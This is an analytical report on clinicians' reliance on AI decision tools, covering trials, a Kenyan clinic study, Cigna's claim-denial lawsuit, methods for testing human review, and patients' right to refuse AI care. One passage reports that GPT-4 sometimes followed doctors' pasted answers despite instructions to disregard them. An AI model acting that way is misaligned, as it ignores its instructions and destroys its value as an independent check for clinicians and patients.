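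Participants in a smaller study also accepted many wrong recommendations despite immediate feedback. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, one per vignette, of which 11 were wrong. After each vignette, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost 10 points. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones.

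The count of rejections includes unanswered cases, the same problem as with the sepsis alerts that nurses closed without answering. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers recorded a rejection when one of them failed to answer in time. Without those 50 cases, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

The clinicians made the right call, either accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, in about 66% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48%, so they were not accepting blindly. On average, they also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations before anyone had told them which ones were wrong, but they often accepted advice they doubted.

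The researchers recruited participants for this pilot study through a paid online panel and did not check their licences. They also say they were not testing whether participants could diagnose or prescribe independently, which is not most nurses' job. The result is weak evidence of how well a nurse judges an alert about a patient she has looked after all night.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

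Some clinicians give the software's advice almost no weight. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong in five of the 24 cases.

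Dermatologists who started with a correct answer stayed correct in 487 of 569 cases (86%) when the AI was wrong. But they switched from a wrong answer to the correct one in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where the AI was right. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The 86% is not directly comparable with the 50% in the nurses' study, because it covers only cases that the dermatologists had already got right. Over all 1,115 wrong recommendations, their final answer was correct in 490, or 44%. In most of the other cases, 543, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the AI's advice and stayed wrong. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these dermatologists were only unsure. The AI's advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 82 cases, about 7% of the 1,115.

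Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis first, so nobody can tell how many of the 374 acceptances the AI caused. Some participants would have made the same mistake alone. To measure how much harm a tool does, a hospital needs to know what its clinicians would have decided without it, as well as how many wrong recommendations they accept.

The dermatologists differed from the nurses in other ways too. They were specialists working in their own field, with an average of 15 years' experience, and the more experienced ones relied less on the AI. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway in either direction.

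### Why wrong advice gets through

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as well as a right one. NEJM Clinician calls this danger a "fluency trap". A junior doctor who is guessing will often hesitate or admit it, and supervisors learn to listen for that. A model's confidently worded paragraph about the wrong disease may contain no such clue, particularly if most of its facts are true.

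Checking a recommendation can also take as long as doing the work unaided. To verify a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to read the history, examine the patient and think through the alternatives, which is the work the tool was meant to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. An exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations in the cases they found difficult, which are the cases where clinicians most need to know whether the tool is right.

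Checking a tool feels pointless when it is usually right. If software is wrong in one case out of 100 and a proper check takes three minutes, a doctor who checks every case will spend five hours checking for each error the software makes. Without checking, the doctor will still be right 99 times out of 100, so for a long time experience will seem to justify skipping the check. Participants in the experiments had much more reason to stay alert, because the advice they received was wrong in 21% to 52% of cases.

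Time pressure probably makes clinicians miss more wrong recommendations, but these experiments barely tested it. The doctors in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes per case, which is more than many clinics allow. In the nurses' study, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations and those without a limit accepted 49.5%, but the two groups saw different cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

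In real care, feedback comes late or never. A patient whose cancer the software missed may go to another hospital a year later, where nobody knows which tool was used on the first scan. A patient who receives antibiotics for an infection he never had will probably get better, and his doctor may conclude that the alert was right. The doctors made the same mistake with the useless drug, even though they had seen 60 outcomes in a row.

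### Rejecting correct advice

Patients can also be harmed when a clinician ignores correct advice, as prescribers often did with the warnings about drugs for patients with poor kidney function.

The dermatologists' results suggest that clinicians can disregard a lot of correct advice. Their final answers were right in about 65% of cases and the AI was right in 79%, so copying it every time would have raised their accuracy by about 14 points. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the researchers decided how accurate the AI would be and the dermatologists had only a photograph. But the dermatologists knew roughly how accurate the AI was, and they still kept nine out of ten of their wrong answers in cases where it was right.

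Language models raise the same problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez gives the scores as 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those with conventional resources only, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Rejected advice does not explain the whole gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who had access to it. Some may have asked it the wrong questions or left out facts it needed, and so never saw its best answer.

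GPT-4 dates from 2023, and research on how doctors use language models lags well behind the models. More recent studies still find both dangers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which used models that were new at the time, the models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, who may have needed no help or may have ignored it. Biased output took away much of the benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a tool that makes suggestions during the consultation, reports signs of over-reliance.

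As models improve, rejecting correct advice becomes a more common mistake than accepting wrong advice. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong recommendations and reject 16.5% of correct ones, the rates from the nurses' study. If the tool is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations they will reject about 157 correct ones and accept 25 wrong ones. The two mistakes are equally common when the tool is right about 75% of the time, and below that level accepting wrong advice is more common.

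Real clinicians would probably reject less of the advice from a better tool, so the actual numbers would be less lopsided. The two mistakes also differ in severity. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may choose another acceptable treatment, whereas accepting a single wrong dose can kill the patient. Still, a hospital cannot treat every override as evidence that human review is working, because some overrides reject advice that would have helped the patient.

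### What happened in Nairobi's clinics

The most detailed evidence from working clinics comes from Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics belonging to Penda Health, a primary care network. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Within each clinic, clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not.

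AI Consult checks the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has advice that the clinician may ignore. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but may then leave the decision unchanged.

The software therefore checks the clinician's work, whereas in most of the experiments the clinician checked the software's. A wrong alert does harm mainly if it leads the clinician to abandon a sound plan. It is harder to guard against a wrong green mark, because it can reassure a clinician who was about to look again.

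Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the reported figures, roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. A hospital with fewer errors to begin with should expect a smaller gain.

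The benefit to patients is less certain. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients responded. The physicians rated the visits from written records, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes, which the tool encouraged. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped write the paper and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

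#### Ignored alerts

Penda's clinicians often ignored correct advice. They had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves and did so in only about 60% of visits, and an audit found many cases in which they had not acted on correct and useful feedback. Penda also ran the new version invisibly for clinicians who did not have access to it, so it could compare how often visits in the two groups ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than the clinicians who saw nothing.

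Managers reviewed the red alerts and found that most were sound. They then coached clinicians individually, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. Many clinicians were surprised by where they stood. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

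Penda's measure is uncomfortably close to the compliance scoring that can push nurses into following false sepsis alerts. Penda had checked the quality of its alerts first, and it used the figures for coaching and praise. But the measure counts a clinician who rejects a bad alert for a good reason the same as one who never read it.

An overall fall in errors also does not show how often clinicians followed a red alert that was wrong. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but such harm would be reported only if someone noticed it and connected it to the advice.

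#### Breast screening in Sweden

Screening programmes offer similar evidence that clinicians can do better overall with AI, even if individual errors mislead them. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI-supported group found more cancers without more false alarms.

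Those results are consistent with the experiment with 27 radiologists. The experiment measured what happened when a suggestion was wrong, while the trial measured the average over all the women screened. A tool that is nearly always right can have a large overall benefit even though radiologists miss many of its few mistakes, but the women affected by those mistakes still need someone to catch them.

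### From vignettes to wards

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and others working with AI. About 86% reported positive findings, so the negative results from experiments on planted errors are in the minority. But researchers mostly measured short-term performance on a task, and only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patient outcomes.

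The percentages from vignettes do not transfer to a ward, where they may be too high or too low. A ward offers more chances to catch a mistake. The doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or wait an hour, and a pharmacist or nurse may object to the order before it is carried out. Clinicians also have choices that most experiments remove. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI treatment recommendation, rejected another part or put off the decision, responses that an experiment with only "accept" and "reject" buttons cannot record.

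An AI tool's errors are easier to miss on a ward than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment have one task and no interruptions, they may suspect that the researchers are testing them, and they see errors often enough to stay wary. A doctor on a ward is more tired and, if the tool is good, sees errors less often. The tool may have been right about every patient for a month.

The general finding that wrong advice makes clinicians more likely to decide wrongly has stronger support. Studies have found this effect in radiologists, general doctors and specialists, with both images and text. Even the dermatologists who were reluctant to change their minds became less accurate when the AI was wrong, by seven points. The size of the effect in ordinary care is still unknown. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and cannot show how large or lasting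 the harm is.

A hospital therefore should not use 50%, or 86%, as its own detection rate in a risk assessment, and it has no grounds for assuming that its clinicians will catch nearly every wrong recommendation. Staff could catch a high share of a sepsis model's errors on a ward where nurses know their patients and have time to examine them, but a low share on another ward in the same hospital where agency staff cover the night shift.

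## Testing and strengthening human review

Before a hospital can measure how many errors its clinicians catch, it has to know whether they are reviewing recommendations at all. A signature doesn't show whether a clinician considered a decision or approved it without reading it. A group of patients and the American health insurer Cigna have been arguing in court since 2023 about the difference between reviewing a decision and merely signing it.

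### The signatures at Cigna

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

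At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor spent two minutes reading each file, the same claims would take 10,000 hours, or about two months' work for thirty full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the process, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

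Cigna rejects much of this account. It describes PxDx as simple code-matching without AI, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after the patient has received them. It says PxDx automatically approves 94% of the claims it is applied to, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

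The 94% figure doesn't show how doctors handled the remaining claims, which is the subject of the main allegation. Cigna's list of what its directors review also leaves out the patient's medical record. If the list is complete, a director could do little more than repeat the comparison the software had made.

At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he let these claims proceed because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

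Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on August 12. Twelve days later, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent other Cigna members. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how long its doctors spent on each claim. When the parties filed in August, the court had not decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

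### SB 1120

California has since tightened its rules for insurers through SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It became law on September 28, 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2025. Insurers may still use software to help review claims, but a licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide whether care is medically necessary (Brown and Grimm, 2025, *Healthcare AI 2025*). According to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*, that person must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. By contrast, AB 1979 requires hospitals only to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise judgment.

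California's *SB 1120* (2024) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by describing its system as plain code-matching. A health plan that wilfully violates it commits a crime, and, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, regulators can also impose administrative penalties.

A doctor could still open a record, glance at it and sign. To prove this, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spent, which records they opened and how often they disagreed with the software when it was wrong. A hospital needs much the same data about its own clinicians, but the data can mean something different there.

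### Coverage review and bedside care

A coverage reviewer works from documents, so if she has not opened the patient's file, she cannot know whether the patient needed the test. A nurse who answers a sepsis alert may have looked after the patient all night and can have good reason to reject the alert in two seconds. A very short review time is therefore strong evidence that the coverage reviewer's check was inadequate, but weak evidence that the nurse's was.

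Coverage mistakes are also easier to notice and undo. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay gets a letter explaining how to appeal, and if the treatment has already taken place, the insurer can correct its mistake by paying. A hospital patient who receives the wrong drug because a doctor accepted a bad recommendation may never find out that software was involved, and paying later won't reverse the harm. Hospitals can't wait for complaints and have to look for accepted errors themselves. (Some insurers' decisions come before treatment, and a wrong denial can then delay care as well.)

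Both kinds of reviewer respond to what their employer measures. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. A hospital that ranks its doctors by how quickly they clear recommendations should expect them to sign many without much review.

### Two teams with the same override rate

A hospital's override rate does not prove that its clinicians are reviewing the software's recommendations. Suppose two teams each receive 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Team A reads the charts and rejects 107 recommendations, 50 of them wrong and 57 right. Team B also rejects 107, but chooses them at random. Since 5% of all the recommendations are wrong, Team B should catch only about five of the wrong ones.

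| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 50 | about 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 1,900 | 57 | about 102 |
| Override rate | 5.35% | 5.35% |
| Detection rate | 50% | about 5% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | about 95 |

A manager who saw only the override rates would think the teams were equally careful. A perfect team would reject the 100 wrong recommendations and nothing else, so its override rate would be 5%, slightly lower than either team's. Pushing staff to override more often would not necessarily bring them closer to that team's accuracy.

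The detection rate isn't enough either, because it ignores the correct recommendations that clinicians reject. If each of those rejections led to a wrong decision, Team A would make 107 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it had accepted every recommendation. Team B would make about 197. Team A probably makes fewer than 107, because rejecting good advice doesn't always lead to bad care, but the hospital can't be sure until it knows what its clinicians do instead of following that advice.

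### Measuring what reviewers catch

For a sample of cases, the hospital should record the clinician's first judgment, the software's output and the final decision. The first judgment helps separate mistakes the software caused from those the clinician would have made alone.

The clinician has to enter her first judgment before the software shows its answer, and she should not be able to change that entry afterwards. This takes extra time, so a hospital may manage only one session a week in each department.

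#### Auditing accepted recommendations

The errors that clinicians missed are all among the AI recommendations they accepted. Many hospitals would still start an audit with the overrides, because these are fewer and look like the cases where something went wrong.

Team A's hospital could check all 107 rejections and find that 50 were justified. It could also check a random 400 of the 1,893 accepted recommendations and might find 11 wrong ones. That would suggest about 52 wrong recommendations among all those accepted, and a detection rate of about 49%. Because the estimate rests on only 11 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 63%. At five minutes a chart, the audit would take about 42 hours.

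The auditors should decide what the right answer was before they see the software's recommendation. Otherwise it may sway them too, and they will miss the same errors as the clinicians.

#### Planting errors in a simulation

A hospital can also test its own staff as researchers do in experiments, by planting deliberately wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors. This is faster than an audit because the testers already know which recommendations are wrong.

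Tests with planted errors should be run in a simulation, not on live patients. If clinicians caught only half of the errors, the patients affected by the rest would get the wrong treatment because of the test. A tester assigned to correct missed errors might step in too late or miss one too. The hospital can instead use old cases with known outcomes, with the patients' names removed, in a training copy of its record system.

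Test cases should look like ordinary work and include subtle errors, such as a dose that ignores a recent kidney test, as well as obvious ones. If 5% of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, a realistic test with 20 planted errors needs 400 cases. Twenty clinicians dividing these cases between them would spend an hour each, at three minutes a case. The hospital could save time by making half of the recommendations wrong, but the participants would then be warier than they are on the ward. The hospital should also run part of the test at the pace of a busy shift, with interruptions.

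If the clinicians catch 10 of the 20 errors, the measured detection rate is 50%. But with so few errors, the 95% interval (a range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from roughly 27% to 73%, so the hospital can't tell whether its staff catch most errors. If they caught 50 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%. Even catching 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of 83%, which would mean missing about one error in six.

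Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. An improvement from 10 to 14 out of 20 after a training course could easily be due to chance. Hospitals that use the same software could run the same test and pool their results, although they would still need to check for large differences between sites.

#### Timing the review

The system can record when a clinician opened a recommendation, when she decided, and whether she looked at the chart in between. A few experienced clinicians can first be timed as they review a set of cases properly, to provide a baseline. If none of them needs less than 40 seconds to check a proposed prescription, and clinicians on a ward approve half of their prescriptions in under five seconds, at least half of the ward's prescriptions are not being checked properly.

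A short review time can show that a review was a sham, but a long one doesn't prove that the doctor checked the recommendation, since she may have left the screen open while she took a phone call. The hospital should look at review times by ward and type of recommendation, under the same limits as other override data. It should first ask whether the schedule leaves enough time for a proper check.

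### Which remedies have worked in trials

#### Warnings beside doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether an on-screen warning helps doctors judge advice from a language model. They gave 72 doctors six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

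Some of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be quite small.

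This is the most relevant of the trials, because the researchers planted errors and tried to help doctors deal with them. But the 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, not a detection rate. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. The doctors saw both cues together, so nobody can tell which one helped. The study is a preprint, posted in June 2026.

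A traffic light based on other models gives the doctor a second piece of AI advice. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to check it. A hospital that installs such a light should include such cases in its seeded-error tests.

#### Letting the clinician answer first

A doctor who sees the software's diagnosis first may find it hard to think of another, so it seems sensible to have her commit to her own answer beforehand. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared software-first and doctor-first diagnosis with 70 American doctors. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's.

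Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first, using only conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

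These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The researchers did not describe planting any errors, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, so doctors who relied on it usually gained. Relying on a less accurate tool, or on a good tool in the few cases where it is wrong, could do harm. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. The other group gave no answers before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could not count how often the AI made that group's decisions worse.

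The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when GPT-4 did. The doctors had pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and GPT-4 sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to disregard them. A hospital that records doctors' first judgments should therefore keep them out of the software until it has produced its own answer, because a second opinion that copies the first can't serve as a check.

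The trial gives little reason to require either order in everyday use. Answering first is still worthwhile in audits, and while a tool is new and the hospital doesn't know how often it is wrong.

#### Explanations

An explanation might help a clinician spot an AI's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups each saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which were a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

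The radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains were 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list, and both could be due to chance.

When GPT-4 was wrong, however, step-by-step reasoning seems to have offered little protection. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in about 30% of those cases. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so in 25% to 31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. Radiologists who saw the list did much worse, giving GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes the options look complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

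Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a plain diagnosis. Much of the benefit probably came from correct advice, which radiologists accepted more than 90% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when the researchers asked it to reason in steps (80% against 75%), but the benefit remained after they adjusted for this difference.

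The radiologists also may not have checked the reasoning closely. They accepted a correct diagnosis in 94% of cases when the step-by-step explanation contained an error and in 91% when it did not. All these comparisons are based on few wrong diagnoses, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

A hospital should therefore not assume that explanations make a tool safer. It can run its seeded-error test with and without the explanations, and look for another remedy if they don't help clinicians catch more errors.

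#### Training and second readers

None of these trials compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so they can't show how much training helps, but they do suggest that training alone isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even after a 20-hour course. The traffic-light trial required at least ten hours of training, according to its listing on ClinicalTrialsFinder, and the cues still improved doctors' scores. Training on the tool's known mistakes might work better than a general course. The hospital can easily test this by repeating the seeded-error test with new cases a few months later.

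If each of two readers catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. The second reader adds much less if both find the same errors difficult. Two tired doctors who have read the same confidently worded paragraph from the software will probably miss many of the same errors, so the second reader should work without seeing the software's answer or the first reader's decision.

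A second reader also increases the number of good recommendations that the team rejects. If two readers with Team A's record worked independently and either could reject a recommendation, they would catch about 75 of the 100 wrong ones but reject about 112 right ones, nearly twice as many as before. A third person could settle the disagreements, but this would cost more. None of the three trials tested these arrangements. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, compared AI support with ordinary reading by two radiologists, but did not test whether a second reader catches the AI's errors. For now, it makes sense to reserve second readers for decisions where a missed error could kill or permanently injure someone.

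### When review cannot make a tool safe

Before it runs the test, a hospital should decide what result would make it restrict or withdraw a tool, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse a poor score. The natural baseline is care without the tool.

Suppose a hospital's software proposes 10,000 drug doses a year and 50 of them are dangerously wrong. The hospital estimates from its records that doctors working without the software would give about ten dangerous doses in the same number of orders. To do as well with the software, the doctors would have to catch at least 40 of the 50 errors, a detection rate of 80%.

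If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the interval of 27% to 73% means that roughly 14 to 36 dangerous doses a year would reach patients. Even the low end is worse than care without the tool, so the hospital can act without a larger test. If they catch 16 of 20, the result matches the 80% target, but the true rate could be as low as 56%, so the hospital should restrict the tool while it tests further rather than treat the result as a pass.

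Restricting a tool is often better than removing it. If doctors catch nearly every error in adult doses but few in children's, the hospital can switch the software off for children. It can add a fixed maximum dose that the software may not exceed. It can also let the doctor write the order first and have the software check it, as in Nairobi's clinics. After any of these changes, or a major software update, the hospital needs to test again because the mix of errors will have changed.

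Clinicians cannot review some tools' predictions case by case. If software predicts from a scan how a tumour will respond to treatment, using patterns that no radiologist can see, a radiologist has little basis for disagreeing with a particular prediction, and more time or training won't help much. The hospital then has to judge the tool as it would a laboratory test, by how often it is wrong and what happens to patients when it is. If the error rate would be unacceptable without a human reviewer, the hospital should withdraw the tool, because having a reviewer sign off on its predictions does not make them more accurate.

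## Answering a patient who asks for human-only care

A patient may not want an AI tool used in her care even if it has passed every test the hospital set. She may not want a software company to have her records, or she may want her doctor to think about her case without seeing a machine's suggestion. A request for "no AI" can mean several things, and a hospital that guesses wrong may refuse something it could easily have granted.

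### What the patient may want

Suppose a man has a mole checked at a clinic where software classifies photographs of skin as benign or malignant. He might only want to be told that the clinic uses the software. He might want to refuse to have his photograph run through it. He might not mind the software as long as a dermatologist makes the diagnosis. If he already has a result, he might want a second dermatologist to look at the mole, or he might want to contest the result because the clinic used the wrong photograph.

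Assuring a patient that "a doctor always makes the final decision" would satisfy him if he wanted a human to decide, but not if he wanted to keep his photograph off a company's server. A second opinion would be of limited use if the second dermatologist had already seen the software's answer.

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, suggest finding out whether the patient wants the technology kept away from her and her data, or wants the institution to provide care in a different way. They give more weight to the first request, because a separate service takes staff, time and equipment. The paper covers large language models, but the distinction applies to other AI tools too.

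Patients often need both a right to refuse AI and an available alternative. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right of refusal does little for them "when there is no alternative in favour of which to refuse".

### Refusing treatment and refusing a tool

An adult able to make the decision can generally refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. That right covers what is done to her body, and it may not extend to how staff analyse a sample she has agreed to give. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses AI in the UK's National Health Service, finds it unclear whether a patient could refuse to let AI analyse slides of her tissue. British law has traditionally left such choices to professionals. She could refuse the biopsy, but then she would have no diagnosis.

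American law requires doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding whether to accept a service. Whether doctors must mention AI therefore depends partly on how much patients care about it. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors rarely mention decision support, such as software that reads heart tracings, even though it affects treatment.

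In surveys cited by Mello, Char and Xu, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health care systems to use it responsibly. When asked about notification, 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be told about the use of AI in their care.

The 60% comes from a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, which asked about a provider relying on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. "Relying on" suggests a doctor who defers to the software, and people might object less to one who uses it to check her own diagnosis. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time, so opinions may have changed since.

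None of these questions was about whether people would refuse the tool, and someone can want to know about AI and still accept it. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an older study, reported focus groups in which participants wanted to be able to opt out if they felt strongly, and to correct an AI recommendation they thought was wrong. But they were discussing a general principle, not deciding whether to wait longer for their own scan. As late as October 2026, Temsah and colleagues wrote that several questions still needed research, including how many patients want to decline and why. A hospital would learn more from counting the requests it receives than from these studies.

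### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law contains a right that sounds closer to human-only care. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Such decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards. If an institution relies on a contract or consent, the patient can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

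Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, so it does not apply if a dermatologist considers the software's answer and then makes her own diagnosis. A token signature would not be enough to avoid Article 22. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, explains that Europe's data protection regulators require meaningful involvement by a competent person who can change the decision. She doubts that a doctor's involvement always meets this standard, given the evidence of automation bias.

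In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. The Court held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision, even though the bank formally decided whether to lend, because a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The ruling could also apply to hospitals, though the Court did not consider medicine. Suppose software ranks referrals to a specialist, and doctors accept 99 of every 100 low-priority rankings without opening the file. A patient who waited six months could argue that the software made the decision. Her case would be much weaker if the doctors had read each referral and found the ranking correct. The hospital would need records of their review to show that they had done so.

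Article 22 of the GDPR does little for a patient who wants no AI at all, because a hospital can comply by properly involving a doctor who still uses the tool. The exception for explicit consent also leaves a gap, since, as van Kolfschooten notes, informed consent in health law requires access to alternative treatment but consent under the GDPR does not. Patients can refuse an operation by an autonomous robot, but refusing doesn't entitle them to a human surgeon.

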